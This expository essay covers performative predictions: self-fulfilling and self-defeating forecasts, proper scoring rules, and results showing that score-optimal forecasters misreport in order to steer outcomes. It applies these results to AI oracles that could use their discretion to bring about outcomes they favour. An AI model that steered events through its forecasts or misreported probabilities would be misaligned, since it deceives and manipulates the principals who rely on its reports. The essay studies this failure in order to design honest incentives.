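# Self-fulfilling predictions: do optimality and equilibrium conditions select honest, non-manipulative forecasts?

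## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if announcing it affects the probability of the predicted outcome. Forecasts of prices, elections and traffic are often performative, because people read them and then change what they buy, whether they vote or which road they take. Economists and sociologists have argued about such predictions since the 1920s. Computer scientists have recently returned to the subject because they want to know what an AI system will announce if its training rewards accurate forecasts of events that the forecasts influence.

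Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a small example. A newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the estimate when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the probability of a run becomes

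f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The map f is the reaction function: it takes each prediction the newspaper could announce to the probability that results from announcing it. Some values:

| Announced probability p | Resulting probability f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

An announcement of 0.3 overstates the danger, since a run then happens with probability 0.246. An announcement of 0.8 slightly understates it. At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, one of the brackets in the formula is zero, so f(p) = p and the announced number is exactly right. Each of these three numbers is a self-fulfilling prediction, or a fixed point of f. The newspaper could accurately print any of them, but the bank will probably survive if it prints 0.1 and probably fail if it prints 0.9.

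A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that people's reactions to it make it inaccurate. Suppose that a road jams with probability 0.8 when drivers hear no forecast. If a radio station announces 0.8, many drivers choose another route, and the probability of a jam falls to 0.32. The forecast would have been accurate if the station had not broadcast it.

### The early dispute

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, thought that forecasts normally defeat themselves. In a 1928 book on business forecasting, he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). His example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can expect that, which gives Holmes a reason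 to stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern held that forecasting an economy poses the same problem, made worse by the many more players.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a related worry. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy set off the events that fulfilled it. The name appears in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), though he had used the idea in earlier work. Popper was concerned about objectivity as much as accuracy, because social scientists who make pronouncements about a society influence it, even if they are only trying to find the truth.

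The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a solvent institution in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the week the bank is insolvent. Merton points out that the rumour helped cause the collapse, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His main interest was ethnic prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions for being strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few options besides strikebreaking. People who believe such a prophecy then cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. Merton called the result a "reign of error", and he discussed the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

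Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than the condition f(p) = p. It requires a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) keeps that definition and treats Popper's "Oedipus effect" as a later name for the same concept. The mathematical literature does not require the belief to be false at first. In the bank example, 0.1 therefore counts as self-fulfilling just as 0.9 does, although announcing 0.1 would not be called a panic.

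Two replies to the pessimists appeared in 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. Both distinguish private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish, from public ones. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reconstructs the first paper as a model of the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers form their price expectations partly from the public forecast P, and those expectations affect the price, so the realised price is p = R(P) for some function R. A correct public prediction is a P\* with R(P\*) = P\*. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that one exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, that is, of having a correct theory.

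### When a self-fulfilling prediction exists

For a single probability, the argument needs only the fact that a continuous curve cannot jump. On a plot of f(p) against p, the diagonal marks the points where the result equals the announcement. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because f(0) cannot be negative, and ends on or below it at p = 1, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. Since the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers use, extends this result to many dimensions. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it therefore covers forecasts that spread probability over any finite number of outcomes.

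The traffic forecast shows how this affects Morgenstern's claim. Let the reaction function be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, so that drivers respond to a forecast of 0 as they would to no forecast. Announcing 0.8 gives 0.32, as before, but announcing 0.5 gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The private prediction of 0.8 therefore defeats itself once it is public, even though a public prediction of 0.5 would be correct. Grunberg (1986) later made the general point in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction there is, at least conceptually, one prediction that would be correct.

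How many crossings there are depends on how strongly people react. If f has a slope below 1 everywhere, the gap f(p) − p shrinks steadily as p rises, so it can be zero only once. The traffic function slopes downward, so 0.5 is its only fixed point. The bank function has a slope of 0.4 at p = 0.1 but about 1.2 at p = 0.6: near the middle, an extra percentage point in the announced risk adds more than a percentage point to the real one. That steep stretch is what leaves room for three crossings. With more than two outcomes the corresponding result is Banach's fixed-point theorem. It requires that f bring any two predictions closer together by at least some fixed proportion, which mathematicians express as a Lipschitz constant below 1, and it then guarantees exactly one fixed point. (Banach's theorem also implies that repeated forecasting converges to that point, a matter for the discussion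 of stable predictions.)

Palacio-Vera connects the two shapes of f with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. In his model, when everyone is a tracker and everyone believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not, because people learn from the announcement what to expect of each other. Morgenstern had worried that no forecast could stay correct once published, but among trackers it is more likely that several could.

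Without continuity, a self-fulfilling prediction may not exist. Suppose every driver uses the same navigation service, which diverts traffic whenever the announced probability of a jam is at least 0.5. A jam happens with probability 0.7 if the announcement is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Every announcement below 0.5 is then too low and every other announcement is too high, so the curve jumps over the diagonal and no self-fulfilling prediction exists. One might object to the 1954 proofs on this ground, since voters and depositors come in whole numbers and a count cannot vary smoothly. The objection is weaker for forecasts of probabilities, because if people have different cutoffs, or the forecaster is unsure where the cutoffs lie, a small change in the announcement will usually change the probability of the outcome only slightly. It is stronger when many people follow the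 same rule, as the drivers do in this example.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gets around the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. He proves that a forecaster can learn a randomised rule whose errors average out to nearly zero on a chosen collection of tests, however abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast. In the navigation example, the forecaster could announce 0.49 on two days out of three and 0.50 on the third. Jams then occur on half of all days, and the average forecast is 0.493. This is a weaker kind of accuracy than a fixed point provides, because the rule passes only tests too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.50. On mornings when the forecast is 0.50, the true probability of a jam is 0.1, and a test that looked only at those mornings would expose the error.

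The 1954 results leave two further gaps, which concern less artificial cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The second gap is that the forecaster may be unable to find a correct prediction even when one exists. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and that real forecasters may never learn this.

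### Paying for honest forecasts

Even if an accurate prediction exists, the forecaster may not announce it. That depends on what the forecaster gains from each announcement, so we also need to specify how the forecaster is paid. The principal is the person who asks for the forecast, scores it and may act on it. A single event doesn't let the principal confirm or refute a probability. If the newspaper gives a probability of 0.6 and no run occurs, the forecast may still have been right.

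A scoring rule gets around this by assigning a number S(p, i) to each pair of forecast p and outcome i. We write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, which means that announcing the true probabilities maximizes the expected score. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected score.

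Some sensible-looking payments do not qualify because they reward exaggeration. Suppose the principal pays the forecaster p dollars if the run happens and 1 − p dollars if it does not, where p is the announced probability. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster who honestly announces 0.3 earns 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 dollars on average, while one who announces 0 earns 0.70 dollars.

The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, repairs this. In its simplest form the forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the event has a fixed probability q, the expected penalty is

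q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest at p = q. With q = 0.3, an honest report scores 0.21 on average, a report of 0.2 scores 0.22 and a report of 0.5 scores 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues use an equivalent version in which higher scores are better.

The other standard choice is the logarithmic rule, which awards the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive for p below q and negative for p above it, so the honest report, p = q, again maximizes the expected score. The negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, which is partly why a question about paying experts now also concerns AI systems.

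Both calculations treat q as fixed, which assumes that f is constant and the announcement changes nothing. For the bank, f(p) replaces q, and the second term of the Brier penalty, f(p)(1 − f(p)), also changes with the announcement. A forecaster can now lower the penalty by making the outcome easier to predict, even if the forecast becomes less accurate, so the best-scoring prediction is usually not the honest one.

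### Misreporting and steering

People who ask for a "non-manipulative" forecaster may want one that does not misreport or one that does not steer. A forecaster misreports when it announces a probability that differs from the one the announcement brings about. It steers when it chooses a prediction, accurate or not, because of the outcome the prediction brings about.

The bank example shows that misreporting and steering can occur separately. Suppose the newspaper's owner has bet against the bank's shares and orders the paper to print 0.9 instead of 0.1. The forecast is exactly right, so no later check will find an error, but the owner has very probably destroyed the bank for profit. The owner has therefore steered without misreporting. A forecaster with no interest in the bank's fate might print 0.3 without considering how depositors will react. The true probability of a run then becomes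 0.246, so the forecaster has misreported without steering. A well-meaning editor might do both by printing 0 to calm depositors. This lowers the probability to 0.081, which is lower than any accurate forecast could bring it. Misreporting and steering are therefore not always harmful, and a principal who rules them out may sometimes make a run more likely.

There is still a good case for caring about accuracy first. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that if nothing limits the distance between the announced probability p and the true probability f(p), the principal can conclude nothing useful from the report. The principal cannot correct the number because, in their set-up, only the forecaster knows f. The researchers also say that fixed points are not all one might care about. Ideally, a powerful AI forecaster would not consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, one could try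 to consult it only where there is a single self-fulfilling prediction and that prediction is a good one.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, distinguishes instead between influence and choice. People consult a forecaster to act on the answer, so he sees no point in trying to stop answers from having effects. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would in each case come true (0.8 only precariously). Whichever number the system reports helps determine what happens to her company, but her question gives no basis for choosing among them. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this discretion to bring about outcomes it favours. The distinction seems right, and it explains why the definition of steering refers to the reason for a choice.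 In the bank example, every forecast affects depositors, but only some forecasters choose a forecast because of that effect.

This matters for the hope that AI systems which only answer questions, often called oracles, would be safer than systems that act. An oracle with a strictly proper scoring rule seems to have no stake in anything except being right. Whether that is true depends on the formal condition its designers use to select a forecast. Two conditions dominate the literature. A score-optimal prediction, which most papers call performatively optimal, has the highest expected score when its own effect on the outcome counts, so it maximises S(p, f(p)). A stable, or performatively stable, prediction p\* scores best against the outcome distribution it has itself produced, with that distribution held fixed, so no other p has a higher S(p, f(p\*)). The conditions differ in whether the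 forecaster, when comparing possible announcements, takes the world's response into account or treats it as given. For each condition, and for others such as equilibrium between rival forecasters, the open questions are whether the forecasts it selects match what then happens, and whether it leaves the forecaster a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

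## Why the best-scoring prediction is usually not the honest one

Suppose that a polling institute publishes the probability that a ballot measure will pass, and that some voters like to back the winning side. If the institute announces p, the measure passes with probability

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the real probability. Since f has a slope below 1, only one prediction, 0.7, is self-fulfilling. The institute knows f, so it could print this accurate forecast, but if it wants the best expected score under the quadratic rule, it will print 0.85.

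To see why, take the expected quadratic penalty and replace the fixed probability q with f(p):

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The divergence term, (p − f(p))², measures how far the announced probability is from the probability it brings about, and it is zero for an accurate forecast. The entropy term, f(p)(1 − f(p)), measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It peaks at 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance of happening and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster has an expected penalty equal to the entropy.

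The institute's announcement affects both terms:

| Announced p | Resulting f(p) | Divergence | Entropy | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 | 0.715 | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Announcing 0.85 overstates the measure's chances by 10.5 percentage points but still has the lowest expected penalty, because it makes the outcome of the vote less uncertain. Even announcing certainty, when the true probability is 0.79, has an expected penalty no higher than that of the honest forecast.

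The same split exists for other scoring rules. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines generalised entropy as the expected loss of an honest report, and generalised divergence as any expected loss beyond that. For the logarithmic rule, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

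An accurate announcement has zero divergence, so an inaccurate one can score better only by having lower entropy. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who knows f therefore misreports only when doing so makes the outcome more predictable, as the rule measures predictability. The misreporting is a by-product of steering the outcome, and the score doesn't reflect whether that steering does harm. If the self-fulfilling prediction were 0.3 instead of 0.7, for example, the best report would be 0.15 and the true probability would fall to 0.255, which might be welcome if the event were an epidemic.

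### The slope of the expected score

A little calculus shows when this happens. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. For the quadratic rule, with the penalty counted as a negative score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). This curve is zero at both ends and sags to −0.25 in the middle. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery from 2007, which represents every strictly proper scoring rule by a strictly convex G. Where G is smooth, the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q is

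S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

On a graph, the expected score is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so if q is fixed, the forecaster does best with the tangent at q, which means predicting p = q. This is why strictly proper rules reward honesty in the ordinary case.

Now let q be f(p) and differentiate. The slope of the expected score is

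G′(p) + G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)(f′(p) − 1) = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The term G″(p)(f(p) − p) pulls the announcement towards the probability it brings about. The term G′(p)f′(p) comes from the forecaster's influence, and its factor G′(p) has a simple meaning: it is the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it does not. An institute that has announced 0.7 pays 0.09 if the measure passes and 0.49 if it fails, so it is 0.4 better off if the measure passes. In effect it has placed a bet on the measure, and f′(p) is the rate at which it can tilt the odds by announcing a higher number. (A forecaster who took the outcome probability as given would ignore this term, which is the idea behind stable predictions.)

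At a self-fulfilling prediction f(p) − p is zero, and only G′(p)f′(p) remains. In the ballot example this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the institute gains by raising its announcement. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the entropy by about 0.0012 and adds only about 0.00005 of divergence. The divergence grows with the square of the error, so a small departure from honesty adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy.

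For the quadratic rule G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2. Setting the slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5).

At the best report of 0.85, both sides equal 0.105, so the error is the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 0.5.

The slope is zero at a self-fulfilling prediction in only two cases. In the first, f′(p) = 0, so small changes in the announcement have no effect. In the second, G′(p) = 0, so the forecaster has no stake in the event. For the quadratic and logarithmic rules, this happens only at 0.5. The traffic forecast with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p is an example of the second case. Its self-fulfilling prediction is 0.5, and every other announcement scores worse under the quadratic rule, so the radio station has no reason to misreport.

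But a zero slope can mark the worst forecast as well as the best. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), so that listeners follow the forecast closely. The honest report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, the highest of any announcement. Announcing 1 makes the event happen with probability 0.9 and has an expected penalty of only 0.1.

The calculation also doesn't cover forecasts of 0 and 1, because a forecaster can move away from those in only one direction. If announcing 1 made the event certain, that forecast would be perfectly accurate and its penalty would be zero, the lowest possible. The forecaster would then have a strong incentive to bring the event about.

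### More influence, or a different reaction

The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond. Keep the self-fulfilling prediction at 0.7, so that f(p) = 0.7 + a(p − 0.7), and vary the slope a. Honesty costs 0.21 in every row of this table, which shows the best report under the quadratic rule:

| Slope a | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
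| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.023 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies the same linear reaction and solves it in closed form. If the self-fulfilling prediction is p\* and the slope is below 0.5, the best report is

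p\* + a(2p\* − 1)/(2 − 4a),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With p\* = 0.7 the best report reaches 1 at a slope of 0.375.

After that point the error shrinks again, but a smaller error doesn't mean less steering. At a slope of 0.9, the institute announces certainty and is nearly right, since the measure passes with probability 0.97. An honest announcement would have left that probability at 0.7. A principal who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would therefore find less fault at a slope of 0.9 than at 0.3, even though the institute moves the vote much further at 0.9.

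The slope of 0.5 is where the shape of the problem changes. In the linear case the expected penalty is

p\*(1 − p\*) − a(2p\* − 1)(p − p\*) + (1 − 2a)(p − p\*)².

If the slope a is below 0.5, the squared term has a positive coefficient, so the penalty curve opens upward and has a single lowest point. If a is above 0.5, the curve opens downward, so the best report is always 0 or 1. With a slope of 0.6, the penalty is 0.12 for announcing 1 and 0.28 for announcing 0.

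*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) generalizes this threshold to machine-learning models whose predictions affect their data. It shows that the bowl's upward curvature is at least γ − 2εβ. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves in the prediction, ε how strongly the data respond to the prediction, and β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to the data. For the quadratic penalty, γ and β are both 2 and ε is a, so the bound is 2 − 4a, which is positive only if a is below 0.5.

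The result requires a condition called mixture dominance. Roughly, the expected loss of a fixed prediction must be convex in the earlier prediction that shaped the data. Linear reactions satisfy this condition. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that location-scale families do too, where a prediction only shifts or stretches the distribution of outcomes.

The best report also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report in the ballot example is about 0.795 instead of 0.85, and the measure then passes with probability 0.728. With a slope of 0.6, the best report is about 0.94, while the true probability is 0.84. Reporting 1 is never optimal under the logarithmic rule unless the event then becomes certain, because the penalty is infinite if the event doesn't happen. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage. They find that under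 the quadratic rule, the best report is often at or near 0 or 1 even though the true probability is not.

The forecaster exaggerates in these examples, but it can also understate its confidence if people react differently. Chan also considers elections in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. He calls this model reversion, because extreme announcements pull the true probability towards 0.5. If the measure would pass with probability 0.7 without this effect, the reaction function is f(p) = 0.7 − 0.8(p − 0.5)². The self-fulfilling prediction is then about 0.675. The best report under the quadratic rule is lower, at about 0.648, and the measure then passes with probability 0.683. The institute plays down the favourite's lead to keep the supporters voting. Correcting for misreporting therefore requires knowing how people react, since one can't assume that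 forecasters overstate their confidence.

Chan adds an audit to the linear model, in which the principal punishes misreporting with an expected fine that grows with the square of the distance between the report and the honest probability. He proves that no fine of this kind, however large, makes the honest report optimal unless the honest probability is 0.5. The fine fails for the same reason the divergence does. Both are flat at the honest report, so a small enough misreport barely changes either. Audits can still bring the best report much closer to the honest one. In the ballot example, a fine of (p − 0.7)² lowers the best report from 0.85 to about 0.743. Chan points out that such an audit requires some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how one would fine an algorithm.

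### How often honesty is optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the ballot example can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any such rule and any prediction p\* that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a reaction function for which p\* is the only self-fulfilling prediction, yet some other report scores strictly higher. The function also has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome probabilities.

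Oesterheld and colleagues start their proof from an extreme case in which people do exactly what the forecaster announces, so f(p) = p and every announcement comes true. Because G is strictly convex, some announcement p′ then has a better honest score than p\*. They then weaken the influence slightly, pulling every outcome probability towards p\*, so that only p\* is still exactly self-fulfilling. The score of p′ changes continuously, so if the weakening is small enough, p′ still scores better than p\*. For example, take p\* = 0.7 and a slope of 0.9 under the quadratic rule. An announcement of 0.9 makes the event happen with probability 0.88 and has an expected penalty of 0.106, compared with 0.21 for the honest announcement of 0.7.

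This shows that every rule fails somewhere, but not that any rule fails often. Theorem 2 covers frequency. It states that, under certain assumptions, there is almost surely no interior prediction that is both self-fulfilling and score-optimal. (An interior prediction is one that gives every outcome a positive probability.)

"Almost surely" here means with probability 1 when the reaction function f is drawn at random from a family of smooth curves. Once f is fixed, the best report is either honest or not, so the probability does not refer to how often a given forecaster lies. Nor does it refer to whether the event happens.

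For a single probability, an honest report can be optimal only if the slope G′(p)f′(p) is zero, which requires one of its factors to be zero. Because G is strictly convex, G′(p) is zero at no more than one point, and a randomly drawn curve has its fixed point exactly there with probability 0. For f′(p) to be zero, the curve would have to be flat exactly where it crosses the diagonal. That imposes two equations on one unknown, and a random curve satisfies both with probability 0. The theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of outcomes.

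The assumptions make these coincidences unlikely. The scoring rule and the reaction functions must be twice differentiable, and the second derivatives of the reaction functions must be continuous. The value and slope of a reaction function f at each point must also have a joint probability density that stays below some constant. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing smooth random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

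The theorem applies in practice only to the extent that real reactions resemble such draws. If forecasts have no influence, f is constant, and the assumptions give constant functions probability 0. They also rule out functions with flat stretches, though these seem quite common. People may not distinguish a 4% risk from a 5% risk, and officials often act only when a forecast passes a cutoff. On a flat stretch f′(p) = 0, so an honest report there scores better than all nearby reports.

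Theorem 2 doesn't cover responses with a cutoff, but there too an honest prediction can score worse than a dishonest one far from it. Suppose a regulator inspects a dam if the announced risk of failure is at least 0.1, and an inspection lowers the risk from 0.04 to 0.01. The honest report is 0.04, with an expected quadratic penalty of 0.0384. Announcing 0.1 triggers the inspection and has an expected penalty of only (0.09)² + 0.0099 = 0.018. A forecaster who minimizes the expected penalty therefore makes the dam safer but announces ten times its actual risk of 0.01.

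### How large the error can be

Theorem 2 would hold even if the best report were always within a millionth of the truth, so it says nothing about whether misreporting matters in practice. Theorem 3 limits the size of the error. For a single probability, the bound on the score-optimal report p is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| |G′(p)| / G″(p).

If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, this follows directly from setting the slope of the expected score to zero. With more outcomes, matrix norms take the place of the derivatives. The bound grows with the forecaster's influence and with its stake in the outcome, and it shrinks as the rule punishes small errors more sharply. If f never has a slope steeper than L, the error under the quadratic rule is at most L/2. Under the logarithmic rule it is at most about 0.22L, or less than half as much. (The general bound also suggests choosing a rule that keeps the ratio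 of G′ to G″ small, which is the starting point for redesigned scoring rules.)

An accurate forecast can still be far from the self-fulfilling one, so Oesterheld and colleagues bound that distance separately. Theorem 4 requires L to be below 1, which guarantees a single self-fulfilling prediction p\*. The distance from p to p\* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p\*. Since p\* = f(p\*), the latter is at most L times the distance from p to p\*. Rearranging gives

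|p − p\*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L).

Under the quadratic rule, this distance is at most L/(2(1 − L)). With L = 0.3, the error is at most 0.15 and the distance at most about 0.214. In the ballot example, they are 0.105 and 0.15. If the self-fulfilling prediction were about 0.786 instead of 0.7, the best report would be 1 and the true probability 0.85. The error and distance would then equal their limits, so neither limit can be lowered for L = 0.3.

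As L approaches 1, the limit on the distance grows until it is useless, and a better proof would not help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule there are reaction functions with slopes below 1 whose best report is almost as far from the self-fulfilling prediction as possible. In their illustration, the only self-fulfilling prediction is 0.8. The reaction function rises with a slope of 0.97 below 0.8 and is flat above it. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16. A forecaster who announces 0 lowers the true probability to 0.024 and expects a penalty of only 0.024. That report is wrong by just 2.4 percentage points, but it has made a likely event rare, so even a strict limit on misreporting does not limit how far a forecaster can shift the outcome.

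Both theorems assume that f is differentiable at the chosen report. This assumption fails in the dam example, where the reaction function is flat on either side of the cutoff but jumps at the cutoff itself. The best report is at that jump and is off by 0.09.

### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues computed best reports for many reaction functions to see how large the errors typically are. They began with two outcomes and linear reactions, varying the slope from 0 to 1 and the self-fulfilling prediction over its whole range. For each slope, they recorded the largest error and the largest distance from the self-fulfilling prediction. Both maxima matched the theoretical bounds for slopes up to 0.5 under the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

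When the slope is above 0.5, the largest error falls below the bound. For the quadratic rule, this is because the best report is then always 0 or 1, and the forecaster's influence is strong enough to make that report nearly come true. The largest error over all self-fulfilling predictions is 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5, but only 5 at a slope of 0.9.

The researchers then studied forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic rule. Each forecast is a list p of five probabilities, and the reaction function is f(p) = Ap, where A is a five-by-five table of numbers. They drew each column of A uniformly at random from the probability distributions over the five outcomes. They generated 1,000 such functions and stopped 52 runs that had not finished within 120 seconds, leaving 948.

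| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best report | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are Euclidean distances between lists of five probabilities, so one can't read them as percentage points. A distance of 0.1 corresponds, for example, to overstating one outcome by about 9 percentage points and understating each of the other four by about 2. (With two outcomes this kind of distance is √2 times the gap in a single probability. The binary figures above are all gaps in a single probability.)

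With five outcomes the bounds are much looser. The bound that depends only on the strength of the influence exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average, about four times the mean error. A version that also uses the report's distance from the uniform distribution, in which all five outcomes are equally likely, was off by only 0.064. But a principal can compute that version only after receiving the report, so it can't help the principal decide beforehand whether to trust the forecaster.

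The strength of the influence was also a poor guide to the error, with a correlation of about 0.31. The self-fulfilling prediction's distance from the uniform distribution was a somewhat better guide, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the binary case, where a forecaster that reports 0.5 gains nothing by making the event more or less likely, but gains more the further its report is from 0.5. A principal deciding how much to trust a forecast should therefore consider how far from uniform the honest forecast would be, as well as how strongly the forecast will influence the outcome.

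Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a toy setting that gives an initial estimate, but some of the results carry over to other reactions. Any smooth reaction function is approximately linear over a small enough range, and the gain from a first small step away from honesty depends only on the slope at the honest report. The incentive to misreport therefore doesn't depend on the reaction being linear everywhere. The binary results also show that for slopes up to 0.5, nobody can tighten the general bounds for these two rules without assuming more about f.

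The size of the best misreport, however, depends on the whole curve. Suppose voters in the ballot example respond as before up to an announcement of 0.75 and ignore anything beyond that. The slope at the honest report is still 0.3, but the best report is now 0.75 instead of 0.85, and the error falls from 10.5 points to 3.5. The mean error of 0.100 likewise depends on how the researchers drew their tables. Nobody has shown that the reactions of voters, depositors or investors resemble such random draws, so the figure isn't an estimate of how wrong a real forecaster would be.

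Linear reactions also leave out two situations that matter in practice. The first is a case like the bank run, where several forecasts could come true and the forecaster's score depends on which one it picks. Linear reactions have only one self-fulfilling prediction, except in degenerate cases, so the simulations include no such case. The simulations also leave out cutoffs like the dam regulator's, where a small change in the announcement has a large effect.

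Finally, the simulated forecaster knows f exactly and calculates the best report. A real institute might never discover that 0.85 scores better than 0.7. At a slope of 0.3, the gain is only 0.009 per forecast, which could take thousands of elections to detect. At a slope of 0.9, the gain is 0.18, which a forecaster could notice much sooner.

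## Changing the scoring rule to make honesty optimal

The quadratic and logarithmic rules are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. By Proposition 1, none makes honesty optimal for every reaction function, but a principal might settle for a rule under which the best report is always nearly honest. By Theorem 3, the error of the best report is at most |f′(p)| |G′(p)| / G″(p). The principal can't change how people react to forecasts, but can look for a rule that, whatever probability the forecaster announces, keeps the forecaster's stake, G′(p), small compared with the punishment for small errors, G″(p).

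### An exponential rule

Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this with an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K up to a constant factor, where the principal picks K. Then G′(p) = e^(Kp) and G″(p) = Ke^(Kp), so the ratio of stake to punishment is 1/K everywhere. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is at most L/K. So for binary forecasts, given any limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rule brings every best report as close to the truth as the principal likes (their Theorem 5). If L is below 1, a large enough K also brings the report as close as desired to the self-fulfilling prediction. The principal needs to know L but not f.

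In the ballot example, L is 0.3, so K = 30 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. The institute's best announcement is then about 0.714 instead of 0.85, and the measure passes with probability 0.704.

The rule still gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Since e^(Kp) is always positive, the forecaster scores better if the event occurs, whatever it has announced. This matters when several forecasts could come true. In the bank example, the quadratic rule gives accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected penalty, 0.09. The exponential rule favours 0.9, so a newspaper with this incentive would print a number close to 0.9 and the bank would probably fail. Replacing p with 1 − p in the rule would favour 0.1 instead. Reports are nearly accurate in both cases, but the forecaster has a strong incentive to influence whether the event occurs.

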